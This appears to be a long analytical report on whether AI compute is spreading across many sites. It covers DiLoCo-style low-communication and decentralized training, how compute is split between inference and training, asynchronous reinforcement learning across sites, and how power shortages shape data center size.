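Microsoft needs a fast private network between its Fairwater campuses because synchronous training sends the whole gradient across it at every step. *Low-communication training* avoids most of that traffic by having each site train alone for many steps between exchanges of updates. Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four U.S. regions, over connections roughly 100,000 times slower than Fairwater's. Its tests on smaller models found little loss of quality. But frontier models can have more than a hundred times as many parameters, and the companies that train them can afford the fiber. For those companies, the method's main attractions are that it tolerates chip failures well and can use spare capacity wherever it is.

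### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. As in data parallelism, each site has its own copy of the model and its own data, but it takes H ordinary training steps without contacting the other sites. The sites then work out how far their parameters have moved, and combine the results:

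Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the parameters they all started from, and θ_m is site m's parameters after its H steps. Δ is the average change in the parameters, with its sign reversed so that it can be used as a gradient. A second training rule, the *outer optimizer*, uses Δ to update θ_old, and every site starts the next round from the result.

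Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 at two sites. After 100 steps, it has reached 0.80 at one site and 0.90 at the other. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, so their average, Δ, is 0.15. An outer optimizer that only subtracts Δ from the starting value gives 0.85, the average of the two sites' values. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding *momentum*, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter had also fallen in those rounds, its new value would be somewhat below 0.85.

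A model with 10 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 160 gigabits. To show the saving in traffic, the table lists how much data each site would send over 100 training steps, ignoring how the sites route it.

| Method | Total sent in 100 steps | Largest single exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 16,000 gigabits | 160 gigabits |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 160 gigabits | 160 gigabits |
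| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 20 equal fragments | 160 gigabits | 8 gigabits |

Each exchange is as large as before but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments went up to H = 500 with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Plain DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, and the chips wait while it travels. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the 160 gigabits in the example would take 160 seconds. The startup Prime Intellect ran into this problem with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with H = 100. The contributors' chips worked for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, about 16% of the total time.

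Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, cuts the model into fragments and sends them at different times. Each fragment is still sent once every H steps, so the total amount of data doesn't change, but the peak bandwidth is much lower. The chips keep computing while a fragment is in transit and use the combined version when it arrives a few steps later, and this short delay hardly affects the model's quality.

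Developers can also shrink the updates by rounding each number from 16 bits to 4. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits raised a 2-billion-parameter model's error on unseen data by only 0.09%. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so simple rounding offers little further gain.

Another method, *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), exchanges data at every step but sends only a small part of it. Each chip keeps its own momentum and breaks it into components with the kind of transform used to compress images. The chip sends only the largest components and subtracts them from its local momentum. The rest builds up until it is large enough to send. In tests on models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, chips sent up to 85 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism, and the models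 reached comparable accuracy.

DeMo originally required the whole model to fit on one chip, which ruled out frontier models. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by splitting each copy of the model across nearby chips and using DeMo only for the slower links between groups. It reports much faster training than full synchronization, with similar error.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

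Streaming DiLoCo saves bandwidth, but all sites must still keep pace with one another, so a failure at one site can stop the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that dependence. It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, combines their work. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. One round works like this:

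1. Each learner trains on its own data without stopping. After every step, it sends the syncer a count of the steps and tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one and then allowed a short extra wait so that others could join.
3. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported and averages their changes, with more weight for learners that processed more tokens.
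4. The syncer applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment back. Each learner replaces its old fragment when the new one arrives and carries on.

Each learner's weight is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose a healthy learner takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each, while another has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million. Their relative weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 0.5 = 6. The damaged learner gets 20% of the weight even though it processed a third of the tokens, because its smaller batches gave less accurate gradients. If it had instead taken 12 steps with full batches, it would get a third of the weight.

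Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its chips, with some learners at least 18% slower than others. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no extra wait, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer mostly merged one learner at a time. Adding the short extra wait brought the score back to 37.0 and still kept the chips busy.

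A learner that has been offline for a long time has outdated parameters, so before resuming it copies the current ones from a healthy learner, which keeps training during the transfer. A developer can use the same procedure to add new learners partway through a run.

### What Google simulated and what it ran

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training across eight data centers needs 0.84 gigabits per second with its method and 198 with conventional data parallelism, a difference of a factor of 236. These figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, in which the chips must spend 95% of their time computing. Exchanging each fragment of the model only every 24 steps accounts for a factor of 24, and rounding the exchanged values to 4 bits accounts for another factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 2.5 probably comes from giving each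 transfer more time, since a fragment can travel during two steps of computation.

For a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, both figures would be 400 times larger if the steps still took one second. Conventional training would need about 79 terabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo about 340 gigabits. Fairwater's network, at up to 400 terabits, could handle either, but ordinary connections between data centers could handle only Decoupled DiLoCo. Needing less bandwidth therefore matters most for companies without their own long-distance fiber and for campuses that the fiber does not reach.

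Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four regions of the United States, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data center, because each exchange finished within the time of a single computing step.

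Douillard announced that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The comparison is not very informative, because Google ran the conventional method over the same slow connections. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived" and note that a large-scale project would arrange enough bandwidth in advance.

Much longer distances should not be an obstacle either. Light in a fiber would take only about 200 milliseconds to make the round trip between two sites on opposite sides of the world, 20,000 km apart. That delay matters little to sites that exchange updates every few minutes.

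Google's other headline figure concerns *goodput*, the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training steps. In a simulation where chips fail often, Douillard gives 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 27% for a conventional system that stops completely whenever a chip fails. A better conventional system, which Google described for its Gemini models in 2025, drops the group of chips that contains the failed one and continues with the rest. It reaches 58% in the same simulation.

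| Training system | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, drops failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

All the goodput figures are simulated. Google arbitrarily assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. If chips failed once every eight years, 1.2 million of them would fail only as often as 150,000 do in the simulation, and the advantage over the better conventional system would shrink to about 10 percentage points. The advantage is the same at 150,000 chips, the size closest to the largest disclosed runs of 2026. That would still be worth having on a cluster that costs billions of dollars, but it's much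 smaller than the headline gain.

The benefit comes from splitting the run into learners, whether or not they are far apart. Eight learners with 150,000 chips each have the same goodput as a single conventional system with 150,000 chips, because a failure interrupts only the learner in which it occurs. A developer could put all eight on one campus. Decoupled DiLoCo might make very large campuses more attractive, since unreliability is one limit on how many chips can usefully work on a single run.

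Google trained real models, but on only about a thousand chips. The software simulated a failure in a larger cluster by removing a matching share of each batch. Averaged over text and image tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Scores on individual tests varied by several points between runs, so the 0.3-point difference is too small to mean anything.

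The method could do most to spread training by making use of spare chips. In one experiment, Google started with four learners and added up to twelve more for part of the run, as if chips became free at night. With the total amount of computation held fixed, training took 38% less time than with four learners throughout. Conventional training saved only 20%, because it had to stop and reorganize whenever chips joined or left. Using spare chips this way would suit Google well, since it has several generations of AI chips spread over at least eleven campuses. Both accounts of Decoupled DiLoCo describe experiments with Google's small Gemma models, and neither names a Gemini model that Google trained this way.

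### Does the loss of quality grow with scale?

When sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them isn't the same as training one model on all the data. The resulting loss of quality could become serious with bigger models or more sites. The table shows Google's comparisons of conventional training and Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight learners and no hardware failures. Each cell gives the average score for conventional training first, then for Decoupled DiLoCo.

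| Parameters | Training tokens | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 260 billion | 61.8 / 62.1 | 47.8 / 47.4 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |

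More training data seems to help. The 2-billion-parameter model starts slightly behind its conventional counterpart and ends slightly ahead. The effect of model size is less clear. On text, Decoupled DiLoCo is slightly worse than conventional training at 2 billion parameters and slightly better at 5 and 9 billion. On images, it is behind at all three sizes, with the largest gap at 5 billion. Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the method improves relative to conventional training as scale increases, citing a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues that found predictable gains with size. Their own results are consistent with that conclusion for text but don't show it for images.

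The results after further training were also mixed. Google gave two 5-billion-parameter models the same light training in answering questions. The model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher than the conventionally trained one on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Google ran each comparison only once or twice, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

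More sites make the problem harder. Each learner's changes to the model can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that these arrows are nearly at right angles. The average of M such arrows, each of length R, has length R/√M, so with 16 learners the combined update is a quarter as long as each learner's own. Google corrects for this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6. That is still well below the 38.2 of conventional training, while two to eight learners scored between 36.8 and 37.6.

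Epoch AI uses a more pessimistic figure from the study by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one. By the same rule, two sites would need about 14% more, and the 23 sites of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example about 84% more. Nvidia's synchronous run between Chicago and Virginia lost less than 4% of its speed, and its method does not change what the model learns. On these numbers, a developer with good fiber between two campuses should train synchronously. Google's newer results suggest a smaller penalty at eight sites, which would narrow the advantage of synchronous training.

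None of these studies trained a model near frontier scale. By the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, training Google's 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² operations, half as many as INTELLECT-1. Frontier runs in 2025 already used at least a thousand times more compute than INTELLECT-1. The trend with more data is encouraging, but a developer about to spend billions of dollars on a run would want to see it continue over several more orders of magnitude.

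### Training over the internet

In all the cases so far, one company owns or rents the chips and directs the run. Low-communication methods also let many parties train a model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training *distributed* when it uses several distant sites under one coordinator, and *decentralized* when it relies on chips that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Only decentralized training would weaken the large companies' control over compute.

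Advocates of decentralized training want models that no single company controls. They argue that people and countries that depend on a few AI providers could lose economic and political power, and that cheap, collectively owned models would protect them. Decentralized training might also let models learn from data that its owners will not hand over, such as private conversations or recordings from cars, because the data could stay where it is stored. The roughly $145 million that the field's leading startups had raised by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, is about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing every three and a half days.

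Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. DiLoCo removes much of this delay, but every participant must still hold a complete copy of the model, and consumer chips do not have enough memory for that.

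Pluralis Research gets around the memory limit by splitting the model's layers across machines. It compresses the data that passes between them by up to 100 times and has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The method becomes more practical as models get larger. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines exchange but quadruples the computation they do, which leaves more time for each transfer.

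Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale. Its estimate starts from INTELLECT-1, which used about 6 × 10²² operations. Rounding the updates to 4 bits instead of 8, and sending only a quarter of the values, would allow a model 8 times as large. Since a larger model also needs more data, the run would use about 64 times as much compute. Sending fragments during computation, as in Streaming DiLoCo, could further double the model's size and quadruple the compute.

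Multiplied together, these steps give about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the compute used to train GPT-4 but well short of the largest runs of 2025. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on further savings or on participants with faster connections. Both are plausible, since many contributors use data center servers rather than home computers, but nobody has tested the whole combination at scale.

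Decentralized training has grown very quickly from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in the middle of 2031, five and a half years after December 2025. But if the 600,000-fold increase took five full years, the growth rate was only 14-fold a year, and catching up would take about seven years.

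Epoch AI doubts that the participants can gather enough chips to keep up this pace. The largest active network it found in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, around 300 times slower than a frontier data center could. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to judge how large such networks might become:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days, that would be enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4.
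- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion worth of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a frontier model.

Epoch AI infers from these cases that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. That range looks too high if Templar is the starting point, because Folding@home's peak was less than three times Templar's speed, and a site that cost as much as the Bitcoin network would be about 400 times faster than Templar. Folding@home is also an imperfect guide because training an AI model is a very different kind of computation, as Kryś and colleagues point out. Bitcoin grew large because it pays the owners of its machines, and a training network would probably need to offer similar rewards to attract as much equipment.

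Epoch AI therefore expects decentralized runs to stay behind the frontier for the rest of this decade, though perhaps not very far behind. Even a run well short of the frontier could matter to regulators, who would struggle to inspect or stop a model trained on thousands of machines with many owners. A single developer could also use low-communication methods to split a run among several cloud companies, keeping each part below the size that a government requires companies to report. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any decentralized method that works and run it on far more chips.

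## Does the growth of inference and reinforcement learning spread compute across more sites?

Inference and much of the work in reinforcement learning can run at thousands of separate sites. This gives developers more choice about where to put their chips, but large campuses can do the same work, often more cheaply. If inference grew as a share of computing, large campuses would probably hold a smaller share of a developer's chips without becoming smaller themselves. The shift toward inference is also less certain than most commentary assumes. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

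### Why inference can spread out

Answering a user's request takes only the chips that hold one copy of the model. Serving users does not change the parameters, so the copies don't need to exchange data. A developer can put one copy in Ohio and another in Oregon. An ordinary internet connection is enough for both, because a request of several thousand words is only tens of kilobytes. If one site fails, the others keep working.

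The model's memory needs determine the smallest useful site. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters, like Llama 4 Behemoth, takes up 2 terabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has at least 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the model and the working data of many simultaneous requests. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, such a rack draws about 145 kilowatts. The Abilene campus has enough power for more than 5,000 of these racks, and each could be in a different town and still serve users. Even the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example would fit in six racks, which together draw less than a megawatt.

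### What pulls inference back to large sites

Developers often spread a model over more chips than its size requires. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can give each chip only a few of the sub-networks, so that each chip has less to read from memory and more room for requests. In DeepSeek's design for serving DeepSeek-V3, the smallest unit for generating text is 320 chips. These chips have to be close together, but 320 chips of that generation draw only about 0.4 megawatts, so they need a large server room rather than a gigawatt campus.

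Cost is another reason to bring requests together. To produce the next token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. If each read takes 10 milliseconds, a system that serves one user produces 100 tokens per second. When 50 requests share each read, the same chips produce almost 5,000 tokens per second, at about a fiftieth of the cost per token. The saving levels off when the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or the requests fill the memory.

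A site therefore needs enough users to keep its batches full. Small sites with few users at night would waste much of their capacity unless the developer sends them requests from other time zones. This favors sites with many racks over sites with one, but most of the benefit of size probably comes well before a site reaches a gigawatt.

The best reason to run inference on the largest campuses is that the same chips can also train models. Users send fewer requests at night, so research jobs can use the idle chips. Before a large training run, the developer can send users' requests to other sites and free a whole campus. Chips scattered over a hundred towns can't join a tightly coupled run. Microsoft wants to move different kinds of work between its Fairwater campuses for similar reasons.

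Anthropic has built software that decides which jobs run on which chips and at which cloud provider, across hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic says the software took years of investment. It makes scattered capacity more useful, because a developer can rent whatever is available and still run it as one fleet.

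Some inference is outside the developer's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI estimates that these sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models may have used additional capacity equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. The developer may be unable to switch these chips to research, so it gains little from having them on a training campus.

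### How much distance to users matters

Reasoning models and agents make distance from the user matter less because they spend much longer computing. If an answer takes five seconds to generate, the 43-millisecond round trip across the United States adds less than 1% to the wait. If an AI agent works for ten minutes and contacts the user's computer 100 times, with every contact crossing the country, the total delay is 4.3 seconds, again less than 1%. With a data center on the opposite side of the world, the delay would be about 20 seconds, or 3%.

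Distance matters more for spoken conversation, where people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. It also matters for software that completes code as a programmer types, and for robots and cars that must react at once. A World Economic Forum study, which Asianet Newsable reported on in June 2026, argues that growing inference demand will push computing closer to users and to sensitive data over the next three to five years.

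That argument fits some uses well, but they are still a small part of the market. Deloitte, the consulting firm, put chips for robots, drones and self-driving vehicles at under $5 billion in 2026, compared with at least $200 billion for the powerful chips used mainly in large data centers. It expected companies to spend about another $50 billion on AI servers for their own premises, for reasons such as cost, control and protecting intellectual property. This spending does spread compute, but it is small next to the $400 billion or more that Deloitte expected to go into AI data centers. Some governments also want inference to take place within their borders, regardless of the delay.

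Deloitte also expects smaller inference centers near cities. But based on the numbers above, developers have little reason to pay more for a city site for most chat and agent work, since few users would notice the extra delay from a remote site with cheap power.

### How developers divide their compute

The table shows how much four developers spent on compute for research and training, and how much on inference. The OpenAI figures come from the documentation of Epoch AI's estimates, and the other 2025 figures from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

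| Developer | Period | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than $3 billion | Under a third |
| MiniMax (China) | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
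| Z.ai (China) | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

According to Epoch AI, research took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, so the share for inference rose. No comparable estimate for 2026 has appeared, but Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 has more recent figures for a developer whose sales were growing even faster. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers.

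Anthropic put most of its compute into developing new models, even as demand for its existing ones grew quickly. Its revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of 2025, while its compute and infrastructure expense rose less than fourfold, from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

The apparent fall in Anthropic's inference share, from 40% to under a third, is less certain. Epoch AI derived the 2025 figure from press reports of a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. It assumed that the remaining $2.7 billion was all inference compute costs. The 2026 figure comes from the filing and may use a different definition. The split may also have changed since June. Anthropic's compute expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, more than in the whole first half.

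There is less evidence on Google. SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind takes about 40% of all Google's compute, a figure that probably includes research. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind uses between 32% and 67% of Google's AI compute for all purposes. If both are roughly right, at least 60% of DeepMind's compute goes to research and training.

These figures divide the work by purpose, which only roughly indicates where it can run. When a model generates training data or attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, it is performing inference, but the company counts the cost as research. This inference doesn't need a giant campus, and neither do researchers' small experiments. The part of the budget that must be spent in one place is therefore smaller than the research share, but the figures don't show how much smaller.

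### The claim that inference takes two-thirds of compute

Deloitte predicted that inference would make up roughly two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Many articles state the two-thirds figure as the current share. The only source Deloitte cites for these shares is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of chip maker SambaNova.

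Liang wrote that training had exceeded inference by about 2 to 1 in AI "workloads" in 2023. He described an "emerging consensus" that the two would be about equal in 2025 and that inference would lead by a widening margin from 2026. He gave no data and no figure for 2026, so the two-thirds figure appears to be Deloitte's own extrapolation. He also did not define "workloads", which could mean jobs, chips or electricity.

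There are other reasons to treat Liang's prediction with caution. Deloitte lists SambaNova among the companies that make chips optimized for inference, so he had a commercial interest in it. He was also careless with numbers in his article, giving an Nvidia rack's consumption as 120 kilowatt-hours per day, when a rack that draws 120 kilowatts uses that much every hour.

Deloitte's prediction could still be right for the world as a whole, because the five largest frontier developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, and many other companies run models without training large ones. But a worldwide figure can't be assumed to hold for Anthropic or OpenAI. Deloitte also expects most inference to stay in large data centers and concludes that the world will need all the ones now planned.

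McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference could make up more than 40% of data center demand in 2030. This is a share of all data center power, including non-AI computing, so it is not directly comparable with Deloitte's figure. McKinsey expects total demand of 219 gigawatts in 2030, so 40% would be about 88 gigawatts. At its growth rate of 35% a year, inference would have needed about 20 gigawatts in 2025. That is 44% of the 44 gigawatts that AI used that year, which roughly agrees with Deloitte's estimate of half.

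### Why developers might spend equal amounts on both

A developer can often get the same performance by using more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse. It can train a smaller model on more data than usual, so that the model takes less compute to run. It can also let a weaker model reason for longer or attempt a problem several times. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this tradeoff should keep the amounts of compute used for training and inference similar.

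Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training cuts the compute needed for inference tenfold at the same quality, the developer can use 10 zettaFLOP for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. Under this tradeoff, when training and inference use very different amounts of compute, the developer can reduce the total by increasing the smaller one.

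The exchange rate need not be one to one. Let T be training compute and I inference compute. If multiplying T by 10^β allows the developer to divide I by 10^α, the cost of moving a distance t along this trade-off is:

C(t) = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

At the cheapest point, a small move in either direction saves nothing, so the slope of C at t = 0 must be zero. This gives βT = αI, or:

training share = α / (α + β)

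inference share = β / (α + β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, ten times more training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of 100, and training should get two-thirds of the compute budget. Epoch AI checks this with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. If the developer starts with an equal split of 150 each, increasing training by a factor of 10^0.1 and reducing inference by a factor of 10^0.2 lowers the total to about 283. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

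The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Training or inference would get ten times as much compute as the other only if α were about ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the techniques that Epoch AI reviews comes close to either ratio. For example, training a smaller model on more data can cut inference compute by a factor of up to about 5, but it takes about 16 times as much training compute. If that rate held throughout, training should get 37% of the compute.

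Epoch AI also describes how the argument could fail. Each technique works only over a limited range, so a developer that has made its model as cheap to run as it can may still face an enormous inference bill. Developers also have to choose the size of a training run before they know how many people will use the model. Memory limits may affect inference more than training, and compute usually gets cheaper over time.

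The argument also leaves out research experiments. It compares training a model with the inference that model will perform, but the spending figures above combine final training runs with a much larger amount of experimentation. OpenAI's even split in 2025 is therefore weak evidence for the argument. If most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, as in 2024, the company spent far more on inference than on final training runs.

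Growth also complicates the comparison, because a developer that expects many more users next year should train a model for that demand while serving this year's smaller number. This may explain why Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spent more on development than on inference. The argument is a good reason to doubt that inference will grow to 95% of a developer's compute, but it is too imprecise to show whether the share will be 40% or 60%.

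### How reinforcement learning divides between sites

Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. In the usual form for language models, one round works like this:

1. The training site sends the current parameters to the chips that will generate attempts.
2. Those chips produce *rollouts*, which are attempts at tasks such as solving a math problem or fixing a program. They usually make several attempts at each task.
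3. Software scores the attempts, for example by checking an answer or running tests on the code.
4. The training site uses the scored rollouts to calculate a gradient and update the parameters.

Rollouts can run anywhere because the machines producing them don't need to communicate with each other. The updates need fast links between chips, as in pretraining, so they usually run in one place.

Little data has to travel back to the training site. A rollout of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so 10,000 such rollouts add up to 400 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection carries in about a third of a second. Sending the model's parameters takes much longer. A 2-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 32 terabits, which a 100-gigabit connection needs more than five minutes to carry. A delay that long would make synchronous pretraining impractical, but it is tolerable when an agent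 spends half an hour on each task.

The distant chips can keep working with the old parameters while new ones are being sent. In this *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, the model learns from attempts by a slightly earlier version of itself. If the delay gets too long, the model learns from mistakes it no longer makes, and training can become unstable. Developers can limit the delay or give less weight to outdated attempts.

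In 2025, Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used reinforcement learning over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own machines, joining and leaving as they liked, while one central cluster updated the model. Sending the new parameters to contributors took about 14 minutes on average. The system avoided most of this wait by training on rollouts from two steps earlier, and in smaller tests even a four-step delay did no visible harm.

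About 4.5 times as much compute went to rollouts as to updates, partly because Prime Intellect discarded tasks on which every attempt scored the same, since these taught the model nothing. More than four-fifths of the compute could therefore be far from the training cluster. The model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model that Prime Intellect started from. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is better evidence that the arrangement works than that it produces a stronger model.

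*Echo* (Xiao et al., 2025) compares a geographically split system with one at a single site. Models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained with rollouts on distant, cheaper hardware, learned as fast and reached the same final reward as those trained at a single site. This comparison is more useful to a developer choosing between one site and several, though frontier models are much larger.

Experiments inside a single cluster have been larger. *LlamaRL* (Wu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) separated rollouts from updates for a model with 405 billion parameters, and its training steps were up to 10.7 times faster than with an older synchronous design. *AReaL* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of chips, without losing quality. Synchronous systems waste time because every chip must wait for the longest attempt to finish. Developers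 therefore have a good reason to adopt asynchronous software even on one campus, and once they have it, moving the rollouts to another site is much easier.

Companies do not have to spread training across sites. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, on 512 chips in one cluster. A company that can rent enough chips in one place avoids slow transfers and unreliable machines by doing so.

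### What happens to the big campuses

A developer's research compute can grow even as its share of the fleet shrinks. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly 0.9 million H100e, about half its fleet, for research and training. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026, to around 7 million H100e. If inference then took two-thirds, research and training would have about 2.3 million H100e, more than two and a half times the 2025 figure. OpenAI could put all the new inference capacity in small sites and still need a larger training campus.

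Reinforcement learning could have a more direct effect, because it changes how much of a training run has to be in one place. Suppose half the compute for a training run goes to reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of that half goes to rollouts. Then 40% of the run could take place at other sites. The developer could make the main campus 40% smaller for the same run, or keep the campus the same size and train a model with two-thirds more compute. Developers have so far used extra capacity to train larger models, so the second choice is more likely unless they can't get enough power for the campus.

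## Do power shortages and local opposition lead to more sites or to bigger ones?

Power shortages have so far led to both more sites and bigger ones. Few places have power ready, so developers rent at more campuses and from more suppliers, but the campuses keep growing. The record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Several sites of a few hundred megawatts are easier to connect to the grid than one of several gigawatts, but many developers have stopped waiting for the grid and plan their own gas plants, mostly at very large campuses. Local opposition has delayed projects and helped push new ones toward permissive states, with little sign that it makes developers replace a big campus with several small ones.

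### Why smaller sites are easier to connect

*Grid interconnection* is the approval and equipment that a site needs to draw power from the public grid. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants could serve the new customer at the busiest hour of the year, then builds whatever is missing. Epoch AI puts the wait at over 55 months for requests above 200 MW. More recently, the Dutch bank Rabobank gave a range of 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build the data center itself. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Michael Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview, covers projects up to mid-2026 and reports waits of up to seven years in northern Virginia.

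These figures don't show how much time a smaller site saves. A 300 MW site is above Epoch AI's 200 MW threshold, so splitting a large campus into sites of that size would not by itself avoid the long wait. Smaller sites have an advantage because some of them can use capacity that already exists. Epoch AI's 23-site network relied on gas plants that each had a few hundred megawatts to spare. John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, has said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work".

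Transmission lines also limit the size of a campus. The highest-capacity lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a single 5 GW campus could take up most of one. Delivery times for transformers had also grown, to between two and five years by mid-2024, according to *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). A developer that can use an existing substation avoids much of that delay.

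Large campuses also make the grid harder to run, because supply has to match demand at every moment and a big AI cluster's power use can swing by hundreds of megawatts. Splitting the cluster among several sites would spread those swings over different power lines, though in a synchronous training run the swings would still happen at the same time.

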